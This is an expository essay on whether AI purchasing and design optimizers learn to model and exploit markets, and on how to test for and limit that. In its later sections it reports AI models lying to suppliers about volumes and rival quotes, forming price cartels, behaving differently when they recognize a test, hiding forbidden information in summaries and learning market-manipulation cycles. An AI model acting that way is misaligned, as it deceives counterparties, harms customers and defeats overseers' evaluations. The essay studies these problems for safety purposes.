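Researchers have proposed several versions of swap regret, which aren't equivalent, for games with private information and games played in several steps, such as bargaining. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces profile swap regret. Keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to stop an opponent from gaining by manipulation. The paper gives efficient algorithms with which the opponent's total extra gain over T rounds grows no faster than √T. However, calculating profile swap regret from a record of play is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large game. An auditor might therefore have to check the algorithm itself, because it may be impossible to tell from the purchase records whether sellers have exploited it.

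### Traders who know that someone must sell

If other people know what an optimizer has to do, they can exploit it even if it doesn't learn. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, analyse a market in which one large trader needs to sell. Other traders also sell, then buy back. The price falls further than it should, and the large trader gets less for its holding.

Suppose a share starts at 50 dollars and its price moves by 2 dollars for every million shares that traders sell or buy. A fund that must sell a million shares expects to push the price steadily down to 48 dollars and receive 49 on average. A second trader hears about the planned sale and sells half a million shares first, at an average of 49.50. The fund now sells from 49 dollars down to 47 and receives only 48 on average. The second trader then buys its shares back at an average of 47.50, which returns the price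 to 48. It makes a million dollars, the same amount by which the fund's proceeds fall short of what it expected.

The fund's slope of 2 dollars per million was correct, but its forecast failed because it left out the second trader, who reacted to news of the sale before the fund had sold anything. By the same arithmetic, a contractor who faces penalties for finishing late could lose money to a dealer who buys up the necessary steel and resells it.

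Brunnermeier and Pedersen add that a trader can profit by triggering another trader's crisis, and that the crisis can spread to other traders and markets. A fund can reduce its exposure without modelling any of them by keeping enough cash to postpone a sale, or by keeping its deadline secret. A model would help more in deciding how much cash to hold, which depends on how many others could sell before the fund does.

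### Two sellers that leave each other out

Airlines and retailers often forecast their sales from their own prices alone. Some researchers have suggested that this is harmless because the data already reflect competitors' behaviour. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, tested that idea with two sellers who each repeatedly fit a demand model to their own past prices and sales. Depending on what the sellers know and how they estimate, prices can settle at the competitive equilibrium, the cooperative outcome, or one of many other points that depend on where they started.

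A simple example can produce all three outcomes. Suppose each seller has no costs and sells

60 − 2 × own price + rival's price

units. If both know this formula and neither can gain by changing only its own price, each charges 20 dollars. If they cooperate to maximize their joint revenue, each charges 30.

Now suppose neither seller's model includes the other. What each seller learns depends on how the two prices happened to move together in its data. If the rival's price rose by s dollars, on average, whenever the seller raised its own by one, the seller will conclude that a dollar costs it 2 − s sales. When both sellers fit such a line and charge the price that looks best, they can settle only at

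price = 60 / (3 − s)

| Rival's price change for each $1 increase | Sales the seller thinks it loses | Price where both settle | Revenue for each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$1 | 3 | $15 | $675 |
| $0 | 2 | $20 | $800 |
| +$0.50 | 1.5 | $24 | $864 |
| +$1 | 1 | $30 | $900 |

In the last two rows, both sellers do better than they would at the competitive equilibrium, at their customers' expense. Cooper and colleagues likewise show that sellers can be better off with models that omit competition.

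Good experiments remove this benefit. If each seller randomizes its price independently, s is zero and both end up at 20 dollars. But two copies of the same software with the same starting settings and random numbers will raise and lower their prices together. This makes s equal to 1 and leads them to the cooperative price, even if they never communicate and neither has any information about the other. Copies of a purchasing system could hold prices down in the same way. Hartline notes that the current legal theory of collusion focuses on explicit agreements, and reviews a proposal to regulate pricing algorithms by testing their records for low swap regret.

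Keeping knowledge of rivals out of an optimizer therefore doesn't guarantee that it will compete. Its owner also can't rely on earning the higher profit. If one seller charges 30 dollars, a rival that knows the true formula can charge 22.50 dollars and earn 1,012.50, leaving the first seller with 675.

### Ignoring one's own effect or a rival's

In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022), Narang, Faulkner and colleagues study the general case in which several learners' decisions all affect the data each learner sees. Their simulation uses data on Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. Two companies set prices at eleven locations, and each company's demand depends on both companies' prices. The simulation bases the strength of the demand response on a rule of thumb that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%, so the results are weak evidence about the real companies.

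Narang and colleagues compared players that accounted for every effect with two less informed kinds. A "myopic" player ignores both its own effect on demand and its rival's. A "partially myopic" player accounts for its own effect but ignores its rival's.

When at least one company was partially myopic, both would have earned more at the competitive equilibrium. When a company was fully myopic, at least one would have earned less there. The loser was the company that took all the effects into account, because it had been profiting from its rival's mistake.

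The result for partially myopic players is compatible with Cooper and colleagues' finding that ignorance can be profitable, because the two kinds of ignorance are different. Cooper and colleagues' sellers refit their models to actual sales, so the rival's influence enters their estimates indirectly. Narang and colleagues' partially myopic players plan as though that influence were zero and never correct the error. In the example above, such a seller would expect to sell 60 − 2 × price and charge 15 dollars. If both sellers did so, each would earn 675 dollars instead of 800.

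A seller can correct this mistake without learning what its rival wants. In an algorithm from Narang and colleagues, each player adds random noise to its decisions to estimate how its data respond to everyone's choices, then uses the estimates to improve its own decision. If those responses are linear and the game meets a condition that ensures a single equilibrium, the players converge to it. Each player still learns a response curve, with the rival's price as an extra input. The method assumes that each player can see the others' decisions, which is realistic for posted fares but much less so for negotiated steel contracts.

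Players can also just keep retraining on the latest data, like the re-quoting library but with several buyers at once. Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Towards Performatively Stable Equilibria in Decision-Dependent Games for Arbitrary Data Distribution Maps*, show that this settles if

α > √(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + εₙ²)

where α measures how sharply the players' losses rise around their best decisions, and each ε measures how strongly that player's incentives shift when the joint decision changes. With four identical players, each can be only half as sensitive as a single player could be. The players can estimate these sensitivities while they retrain, without knowing why the data respond. As with a single learner, the point where they settle needn't be the best one for any of them.

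### A procedure for choosing

Four questions can help an operator decide whether a response curve is enough. It makes sense to ask first how much money is at stake, because if the amount is small, the operator may not need to ask the other three.

1. How much could the other side's behaviour cost? For a purchase, take the price at which the optimizer would switch to something else, subtract the price predicted by the curve, and multiply by the quantity. As long as the optimizer can still switch, the extra cost can't exceed this amount. If it is less than the cost of building and supervising a counterparty model, the operator can use the curve.
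2. How many counterparties matter? Count the sellers with output to spare and the rivals large enough to move the price. Many small sellers have little reason to study one buyer. With only one or two, there may be no stable curve to estimate.
3. Can they observe the optimizer's policy? They may be able to infer it from the buyer's name, its deadlines, its pattern of orders or the software it uses. If they see only anonymous orders, a curve can cover most of their response, though it needs re-estimating after a lasting change in policy. If they can see more, the operator should check whether it can hide some of this information before building a model of them.
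4. How often do the dealings repeat? Over thousands of similar rounds, a learning rule with low swap regret can limit exploitation. Over a dozen, its guarantees are too weak, and the operator needs firm price limits or a counterparty model.

A cable maker that buys 2,000 tonnes of copper a year at 10,000 dollars a tonne, and would switch to aluminium if copper cost 10% more, has up to 2 million dollars a year at stake, so the first question doesn't settle whether it must model sellers and rivals. But many producers and traders sell the same metal, and none of them would gain much by studying such a small customer. The cable maker can therefore use a response curve, or even a plain price list if its share of the market is small enough. A buyer of a tenth of the world's copper with a published construction programme would need to be more careful, because traders could buy ahead of it.

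A large fund trading a stock can normally rely on its curve, because its counterparties are numerous and usually anonymous, and it trades often enough to keep the curve up to date. The exception is a sale that other traders know the fund has to make. Such a sale may happen only once, so the fund can't learn from repetition, and in the example above it lost a million dollars. A minimum price and permission to postpone the sale would help more than a better estimate of the slope.

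A sole supplier is the hardest case. In the earlier bargaining example, the price could fall anywhere between 80 and 140 dollars a part, so a buyer that needs 10,000 parts has 600,000 dollars at stake. The supplier knows who is buying and may know the deadline, and the two sides may negotiate only once a year. A model of the supplier is probably worth having in this case, though it could cover only the supplier's costs, spare capacity and other customers. An operator who doesn't want the optimizer to have even this limited model could leave the negotiation to people and give the optimizer only the agreed price.

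## Testing whether a trained optimizer has learned the market

A design optimizer given only a price list can still learn how its suppliers behave. If prices react to its orders during training, and training rewards low costs, then training also rewards predicting those reactions. The builders may not have put that knowledge in themselves, so they need a way to test for it.

### When an agent's choices reveal a model

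Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked in *General agents contain world models* whether an agent can be good at many different tasks without having learned how its environment works. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent sees the current state before choosing an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action, and it never changes. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an approximate list of these probabilities.

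For a steel buyer, a state might be "price at 500 dollars, nothing on order" and an action might be to order 1,000 tonnes. One entry in the list is the chance that this order raises the price to 510 dollars.

A goal is a set of states for the agent to reach immediately, at the next time step, or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences and can include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is general up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The definition applies regardless of how the agent works or was trained.

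Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent determine every probability P in the list to within

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5, n is 51 and the agent always does as well as the best possible one, the error in the estimate of P is at most √(0.5/50), or 0.1. If the agent is only half as successful as the best possible one, the error is at most 0.14. Halving the maximum error takes about four times the depth.

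In the proof, the agent chooses between two ways to succeed. Suppose it has to order 1,000 tonnes of steel 25 times. It can succeed if the price rises after at most r of the orders, or if the price rises after more than r, and it must commit itself to one of these with its first action. If the true chance of a rise is 60%, an agent that is good at such goals will choose "more than r" for every r up to 14 and "at most r" from 15 onwards. The tester can infer the 60% from the switch at 15 out of 25. The tester needs to see only the first action for each r, so the test doesn't require buying any steel. This goal has a depth of 51, with one step for the first action and two for each order.

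The method can miss rare events. For a probability of 1%, the bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent could be perfect at goals of this depth without revealing whether a supplier cancels one order in a hundred or none.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

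A second theorem covers agents that pursue only goals for the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, an observer can't infer any limits on the probabilities from its choices, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to reach the target. A one-step buyer's choices might show that a large order is more likely than a small one to raise the price, but the two chances could be 20% and 10%, or 90% and 60%.

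*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. The bound is looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.1 for P = 0.5, no failures and depth 51. Surprisingly, the result also holds when the agent can't fully see the state it is in, even if every state looks the same. This is because the agent can achieve the goals in the proof by acting at random after its first action, so it only has to know at the start which alternative is more likely to come true.

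But this requires the goals to refer to the true states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need to know the probabilities. Adding a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

### What the theorems say about a design optimizer

The theorems apply to a system that can handle goals about the market, such as "secure 1,000 tonnes before spring without pushing the price above 520 dollars, then the same again before autumn". They don't imply that an optimizer has a market model if its single fixed objective is to find the cheapest bridge. A system trained on many engineering goals at fixed prices must have learned some engineering, but it doesn't need a market model.

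Markets also violate the assumptions. The probabilities change when a mine opens or when sellers work out the buyer's policy, and a bankrupt supplier may never come back. A buyer sees quotes and invoices but little of the stocks and order books. If its operators judge it on invoices, its goals refer to observations, the case Cifuentes's result leaves open.

Even where the theorems apply, the model might be only a response curve. If the states are prices and quantities, the probabilities describe how prices respond to orders and include nothing about sellers. If a state can include "supplier B has withdrawn its discount", the model has to predict what supplier B will do, but it still doesn't have to represent what supplier B wants. Richens and colleagues also stress that they show only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

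### Rewards for shifting one's own data

A system can also learn to exploit the market without learning to predict it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can improve their scores by changing the data they receive. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the learner wouldn't pick it up even with unlimited training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the scoring method stays the same.

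One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own past self. We can restate it as a purchasing system that chooses each month whether to buy normally or hold back. Holding back costs 50 dollars that month because the design is slightly worse, but the supplier then lowers its price and the next month's bill falls by 100 dollars. Training rewards each decision only for the same month's bill, so the system should never hold back. In the original game, ordinary learning almost always produced agents that did the equivalent of not holding back.

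Suppose the owner runs twenty copies in separate regional markets, and every quarter replaces the four with the highest bills with duplicates of the four with the lowest. Copies that happen to hold back often will tend to have lower bills, so holding back becomes more common. When Krueger and colleagues added this kind of selection to the game, with large populations, the agents often learned the behaviour that training was meant to leave hidden. Q-learning, a standard learning method, did so without any selection. In three of five runs it settled on the far-sighted action 80–90% of the time, because its current choice was a good indicator of its choice in the previous round.

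Another approach is to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefits the next learner to arrive. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. There, selection produced faster and larger changes in the readers, though only among learners with an accuracy above 60%.

The setting Krueger and colleagues studied closely parallels a system rewarded for low realized cost, though their work wasn't about purchasing. Such a system can lower its costs with better designs or by moving prices. Its owner might welcome some ways of moving prices, such as spreading out orders, and object to others, such as withholding work from a small supplier until it lowers its price. The invoices look equally good in both cases. The system could also learn to hold back orders without forecasting what the supplier will do, so a tester who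 only asks it for price forecasts could miss the habit.

### What language models bring with them

The text used to train general language models is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*), including some about haggling.

The best-known tests of how such models run a business come from the company Andon Labs. In the first, *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model ran a simulated vending machine. The shortest run by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and tried to close the business. The second version gives each model 500 dollars and a simulated year, and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, adds adversarial suppliers. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude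 Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 with an average final balance of 8,018 dollars. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 15,515 dollars on the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*.

Several models made part of their money by deceiving suppliers. Opus 4.6 falsely claimed to buy more than 500 units a month and got a 40% price cut. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier it was paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as an old supplier's price list.

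In a version with competing vending machines, the models could email each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15, then charged $2.14 after its rivals agreed. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while the newer Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

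A response curve can't produce these moves, because lying about a rival's quote works by changing what the supplier believes while the buyer's quantity stays the same. The models could be repeating tricks from their training text without any detailed idea of the particular supplier, but even that would be knowledge of counterparties that they had before their first order.

A model that bargains well may still misjudge demand. In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had models run 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days. The models' orders didn't affect the prices they paid for stock, but they had to learn for themselves how customers respond to price. Four of the five models earned less than a simple program following standard stock-control rules.

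| System | Final net assets (yuan) | Daily profit lost per machine through poor pricing (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,350 | 30.18 |
| Rule-based program | 210,970 | 4.32 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,430 | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133,920 | 4.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,040 | 1.32 |
| Kimi K3 | 91,520 | 3.29 |

The model that made the most money set the worst prices for the goods it stocked. It earned more by choosing good products and keeping the machines full. Claude Sonnet 5.5 set the best prices but left machines completely empty on a quarter of site-days. So a tester can't tell from profit alone whether a system has learned the demand curve.

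Simulated profits are also weak evidence so far about real markets. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real businesses with 1,000 dollars apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that all 15 had lost money by the end. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of 89 dollars and no sales. However, three days is a very short time to judge a business.

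### A test procedure

A tester can learn more by changing the market and watching the orders. The earlier product, made from 200 units of A and B, is convenient for this. B still costs 12 dollars and A costs 10 + λq, but the tester now varies λ. The table shows how many units of A different systems would buy.

| Impact slope λ | First order, price taker | Where a re-quoting price taker settles, with damping | First order, using the response curve |
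|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed prices) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.04 | 200 | 50 | 25 |

The first order is the most informative, because a re-quoting price taker can cut back later just by reacting to new quotes. The test also depends on how many units the product needs. If it needed only 20, every system in the table would buy 20 units of A, and the results would not distinguish them.

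The procedure has five steps.

1. Train two copies of the system in the same way, except that prices respond to one copy's orders and stay fixed for the other. The second copy is the control. If both make a small first order of A in a responsive market, the cause isn't anything the first copy learned from the price responses. It may be knowledge from text, or a general taste for mixing materials.
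2. Vary the size of the product and the stated depth of the market, meaning the slope that the tester tells the system to expect. A system that cuts its first order from 100 units to 50 when the stated slope doubles can use a response curve that someone gives it. A system that orders 50 units without being told the slope has probably learned it.
3. Look at timing as well as design. Ask for 10,000 tonnes over ten months, with no storage costs. At fixed prices the system has no reason to split the order, so splitting that appears only in responsive markets suggests that it expects to move the price.
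4. Guarantee a fixed schedule of prices and change only the description of the sellers, for example from twenty anonymous firms to two that know the buyer's deadline. If the orders change, the system is using information about counterparties, or it doesn't trust the guarantee.
5. Recover a model from the choices. If the system accepts arbitrary goals, the tester can use the either-or questions described above. If it only minimizes cost, the tester can vary the price of B. A system that buys 25 units of A when B costs 11 dollars, 50 when it costs 12 and 75 when it costs 13 is behaving as though the marginal outlay on A were 10 + 0.04q, which means a slope of 0.02.

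### What a negative result fails to show

A system that passes every step as a price taker may still have learned something about the market, since the incentive in the test may be too weak. With λ at 0.02, using the curve saves only 2% compared with buying B alone, and a system trained on noisy prices could easily overlook that. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, a learner can fail to pursue an incentive through bad luck or lack of data even though the training method has revealed it. The tester should therefore include cases in which ignoring the slope is ruinous, and check that the same test catches a system known to use the curve.

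An agent's choices may also fail to show what it has learned. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might learn a good model but plan badly with it, in which case their method could miss the model. Examining the agent's internal activations might find it. A one-step agent's choices needn't reveal any probabilities, even if it has learned them all, and examining its activations might find those too.

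Another problem is that recent language models may recognize the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 remembered from the Vending-Bench paper that each product had a price elasticity. It suspected that its suppliers were fake, placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. A tester who saw only the orders might have concluded that it kept them small to avoid pushing up the price.

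In a different kind of test, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) found that the same model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the previous version, the figures were 57% and 53%. A tester can't easily correct for this. cheema (2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*) notes that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for the related model Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how the choices changed. Comparing test orders with the system's real purchases would help, if the operator can find similar enough cases.

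A negative result also applies only to the version tested. If the owner later starts keeping only the copies with the lowest bills, that selection can bring out behaviour that stayed hidden after the original training. The operator should repeat the tests after any such change.

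## Limiting what a design system knows about the market

Tests can miss what an optimizer has learned about its suppliers, so a builder may instead limit the optimizer's opportunity or reason to learn about them. Whether these limits are worth their drawbacks depends partly on an older argument about whether AI systems should model people at all.

### Reasons for and against

The 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* compares an AI system to a student taking an exam. A student who studied the subject and one who studied past exams may get the same mark, but the first student's mark is better evidence of knowing the subject. For the same reason, reviewers' approval of an AI's plan is weaker evidence that the plan is good when the AI has studied the reviewers.

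The essay also argues that programming mistakes are less dangerous in a system that knows little about people. If a mistake reversed the sign of the objective, the optimizer would try to spend as much as possible. With only a price list, it could order needless steel, but if it also had models of its suppliers, it could look for the contracts that would be hardest to get out of.

The arguments for modelling people are mostly about usefulness. It is hard to say what a transit system should do without describing its riders, and a system that models people may perform better. The essay concludes that modelling people is worth doing very well or not at all. A response curve doesn't fit that advice, because it is useful but contains hardly any information about people.

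### The behaviorist genie

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, describes an AI that understands objects and technology but can't model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to the behaviorist psychologists, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

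The restriction might prevent several problems. The AI would be worse at manipulating its programmers and might find it harder to improve its own design. It would also be less likely to build models of people so detailed that the models could suffer, or to reason about distant superintelligences that might try to influence it.

Arbital outlines two ways to build such a system. In one, the AI detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to an approved kind of model. In the other, people understand the system's algorithms, choose its every capability, and approve each new subject before the system may model it.

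The first version needs a reliable way to recognize any attempt to model a human or anything that humans partly affect, such as the price of steel. A design optimizer built this way would stop at its own price list unless its builders had approved some market models in advance. A response curve would be an obvious one to approve.

The entry calls the limits on understanding minds "a very severe restriction" and says they would leave most other safety problems unsolved. There might be easier ways to build a safe system, or there might be no class of models that is both useful and harmless. The second version also needs constant supervision. If the system proposed a new human-modelling subject every second, its supervisors would have 86,400 requests a day to check.

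In a comment on Arbital's page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects that it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of effectiveness. He also thinks that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble anyway. The first objection is weaker for a design optimizer whose purchases follow a stable response curve, since it loses little by knowing only that curve. The second applies to a design optimizer as much as to any other system.

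### The exchange between Garrabrant and Shah

Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the 2019 essay, discussed the question with Rohin Shah of DeepMind in February 2021. By then his main reason for avoiding human models had changed. He thought researchers who examine a system's internal workings might, after many years of effort, learn to distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people. He saw much less hope of distinguishing legitimate modelling of people from modelling meant to manipulate them. It might therefore be possible to enforce a rule against all human modelling, but not a rule against manipulation.

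Shah agreed that systems are harder to oversee when their tasks come close to manipulation, but preferred to treat human modelling as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10. Shah thought a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its intended task, and much less on the source of its training feedback. Garrabrant persuaded Shah to qualify this, because a system gets more information about people when they judge its reasoning as well as its results. Shah guessed that this might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, a number Shah admitted to making up, but add only about 1% in a sales or marketing system.

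Shah and Garrabrant disagreed more about where to put effort. Shah thought that systems without human models would probably be unable to compete, and that better oversight of ordinary systems was far more likely to work. Shah also worried that a very capable system that started out ignorant of people could learn about them quickly once it began seeking more resources. Garrabrant didn't claim that avoiding human models was safer overall. A system that can't learn from people how to reason has to find its own methods, and these may be hard to understand. But Garrabrant thought both approaches were worth studying, because their risks differ and neither looked good enough. Shah did favour steering AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing.

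Shah didn't apply the scale to markets, but as a rough estimate, a price list might be at 0 or 1. A response curve might be at 1 or 2, since it summarizes the reactions of many people without describing any one of them. Counterparty models would cover a wide range. A record of a supplier's costs and spare capacity might be at 4, and knowing which false claim a particular sales manager would believe might be at 9.

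If Shah is right about the task, the same software moves up the scale when it goes from choosing beams for one bridge to bargaining with a steel mill over beams for a thousand. The best way to keep it low on that scale is then to give it a task where knowing about the sellers wouldn't help.

### What the options cost

We can price the options using the earlier product made from two materials. It needs 200 units of material. B costs 12 dollars a unit, and A costs 10 + 0.02q dollars a unit when the company buys q units.

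| What the optimizer receives | Units of A | Total bill | Who must know the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quote of $10 for A, with no limit | 200 | $2,800 | Nobody |
| A new quote after each order, with damping | 100 | $2,400 | Nobody |
| A limit of 5 units of A | 5 | $2,390.50 | Whoever sets the limit, roughly |
| A limit of 50 units of A | 50 | $2,350 | Whoever sets the limit |
| A schedule of marginal outlay for A | 50 | $2,350 | Whoever writes the schedule |

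A product made entirely of B costs 2,400 dollars, so the company can gain at most 50 dollars by using A. It can gain the full 50 dollars without giving the optimizer a model of any person.

### Capping purchases

The operator can use the test based on market share and elasticities to limit each purchase to a size that hardly affects the price. At 5 units of A, the marginal outlay is 1% above the price. The optimizer can then treat the price as fixed, and only whoever ran the test needs to know about the market. But the company gets only $9.50 of a possible $50. If the price of B also rose with quantity, caps on both materials might stop the company from making the product at all.

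A limit of 50 units gives the best result for a different reason. A purchase of that size does move the price, but whoever set the limit has already worked out how much A to buy. Working that out requires knowing the price of B and how well B replaces A, so the purchasing side now does some of the design work.

A cap must limit total purchases over a period as well as the size of each order. Otherwise, an optimizer that has learned to split its purchases could order 5 units a day. The cap must also apply to the combined purchases of all copies of the software. If the operator tightens the cap whenever suppliers are short of stock, the optimizer can learn to recognize shortages from changes in the cap.

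### Supplying a schedule of marginal outlay

The purchasing side can give the optimizer a table of prices instead of a single price. The first 25 units of A cost 10.50 dollars each, the next 25 cost 11.50 and the next 25 cost 12.50. The optimizer can treat these blocks as three separate materials in limited supply. It uses the first two blocks, fills the rest with B, and calculates a bill of 2,350 dollars, which is what the company will pay.

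No single price for A could lead to this design. Below 12 dollars the optimizer would use only A, and above 12 dollars only B. At exactly 12 dollars, all mixtures would be equally good. Jennergren (1973), in *A Price Schedules Decomposition Algorithm for Linear Programming Problems*, addresses the same problem in allocating resources across a linear economic system. A single price for each resource usually can't coordinate such a system, but a price that rises linearly with quantity can be used both to find the best allocation and to sustain it.

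Someone still has to estimate the table and revise it when the market changes. If the company's orders for A also affect the price of B, separate tables for the two materials will not show this effect. Using the table also leads the company to exercise its market power, because it buys 50 units when a re-quoting buyer would settle at 100. A company that objects to this could list the price at each quantity instead of the marginal outlay, and give up the 50 dollars.

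The optimizer can work out the slope of 0.02 from the table, so it ends up with a response curve. But it need not learn that there are sellers, because a mine whose ore gets poorer with depth could produce the same table.

Even so, a response curve can be harmful. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained one large trader in a simulated market with 20,000 small traders who tend to follow recent price movements. The large trader's only goal was to maximize its portfolio's value after 2,000 trading days.

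The trader learned to buy for about 26 days, push the price up for 38 days by buying and selling at the same time, and then sell over about 130 days. It went through 8 to 11 of these cycles, with a short pause between them, and made an average return of 37.7%. A simpler controller that received only the price and its own holding learned the same pattern, so it needed no explicit model of the other traders.

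In the simplified equations of Zhou and colleagues, the cycles continue without the small traders but disappear if price impact is proportional to trade size. In real financial markets, impact is roughly proportional to the square root of trade size, so this result offers limited reassurance. A better safeguard is to let a design optimizer buy only what its designs use and never resell, since the cycle depends on selling at the higher price.

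### Leaving the purchasing to someone else

The optimizer can also send its quantities to a purchasing department, made up of people or a separate AI system, which deals with the suppliers and returns only prices. The department then holds the market knowledge. How well this works depends on which price the department returns. If it returns today's price of 10 dollars for A, the optimizer chooses A for all 200 units and the company pays 2,800 dollars. If it returns 14 dollars, the price of A when buying all 200 units, the optimizer switches to B and the company pays 2,400 dollars. That single price doesn't show the optimizer that 50 units of A would have been a good purchase.

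The optimizer could infer the price curve by asking for more quotes. If it assumes the curve is a straight line, quotes of 11 dollars for 50 units and 12 dollars for 100 are enough. If it can also vary the delivery date or the name of the project, it will learn which details make suppliers raise their prices, and so begin to build a model of its counterparties.

A participant in an electricity market can learn about individual sellers from prices. The price at each point on a grid is the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity there. When a generator is running between its minimum and maximum output, its offer price therefore shows up in the published prices. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets* (Liang and Dvorkin, 2023) uses this to infer offers from prices and output in a simulation of the New York grid with 362 generators.

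From three months of hourly results, they recovered about 44% of all the offer prices, with an average error of 0.88%. With a more realistic model of how the grid operator sets prices, they recovered 36%, with an average error of 3.5%. They couldn't recover anything about the 53 generators that never affected the price. The method also assumed full knowledge of the grid apart from the offers, and no steel buyer has comparable knowledge of its market. In related work on the Midwest's electricity market, Hortacsu, John Birge and Michael Pavlin used prices to recover transmission limits that the operator doesn't reveal to participants.

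A purchasing department can reduce such leaks by sending a complete schedule at the start and refusing further questions. It should also fix the delivery date and other terms itself. The optimizer then has enough information to choose a quantity, but no opportunity to experiment on the suppliers.

### One-step objectives

A builder can reward each decision only for its immediate result, so the optimizer has no incentive to give up money this month to get lower prices later. It still has an incentive to learn how the current order affects its own price. In the two-material example, the full bill arrives with the order, so a one-step optimizer could learn to buy 50 units and pay 2,350 dollars. But it loses the ability to plan, so it would have no reason to spread a large order over ten months unless someone told it to.

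In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to restore some of that planning safely. Their method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. In one experiment, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer.

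With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model didn't do this with one-step training, but the hidden signals returned when the researchers calculated the overseer's opinion by passing the summary to a second model and scoring the resulting decision.

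A purchasing supervisor using this method should therefore judge a January order by whether it looks sensible in January. If the score depends on what suppliers charge in June, the optimizer again has an incentive to influence June prices. Under this method, the supervisor supplies the knowledge of how today's orders affect later prices, and the company gives up any strategy that works for reasons the supervisor can't see. The optimizer also has an incentive to learn what the supervisor likes, and its model of the supervisor may include some of the knowledge the builder wanted to exclude.

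Farquhar and colleagues stress that the method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Keeping only the copies with the lowest bills can bring the incentive back. An inspector also can't infer from a one-step agent's choices that it has no market model.

### Training on fixed prices

If the prices in training never respond to the optimizer's orders, it can't learn from them how its orders affect prices. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, compared training with and without this price response in a simulated share market with 900 ordinary traders, whose trading partly followed recent trends. A search program tried long sequences of trades and kept the most profitable ones.

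When its trades moved the price, the program found that it could buy heavily, wait while the trend-followers pushed the price up further, and then sell to them. When it traded against a fixed record of prices, it bought shares while they were below their underlying value and didn't discover manipulation. Mizuta ran the experiment only once, with one set of traders, so it shows that an AI can discover manipulation this way, but not how often it would.

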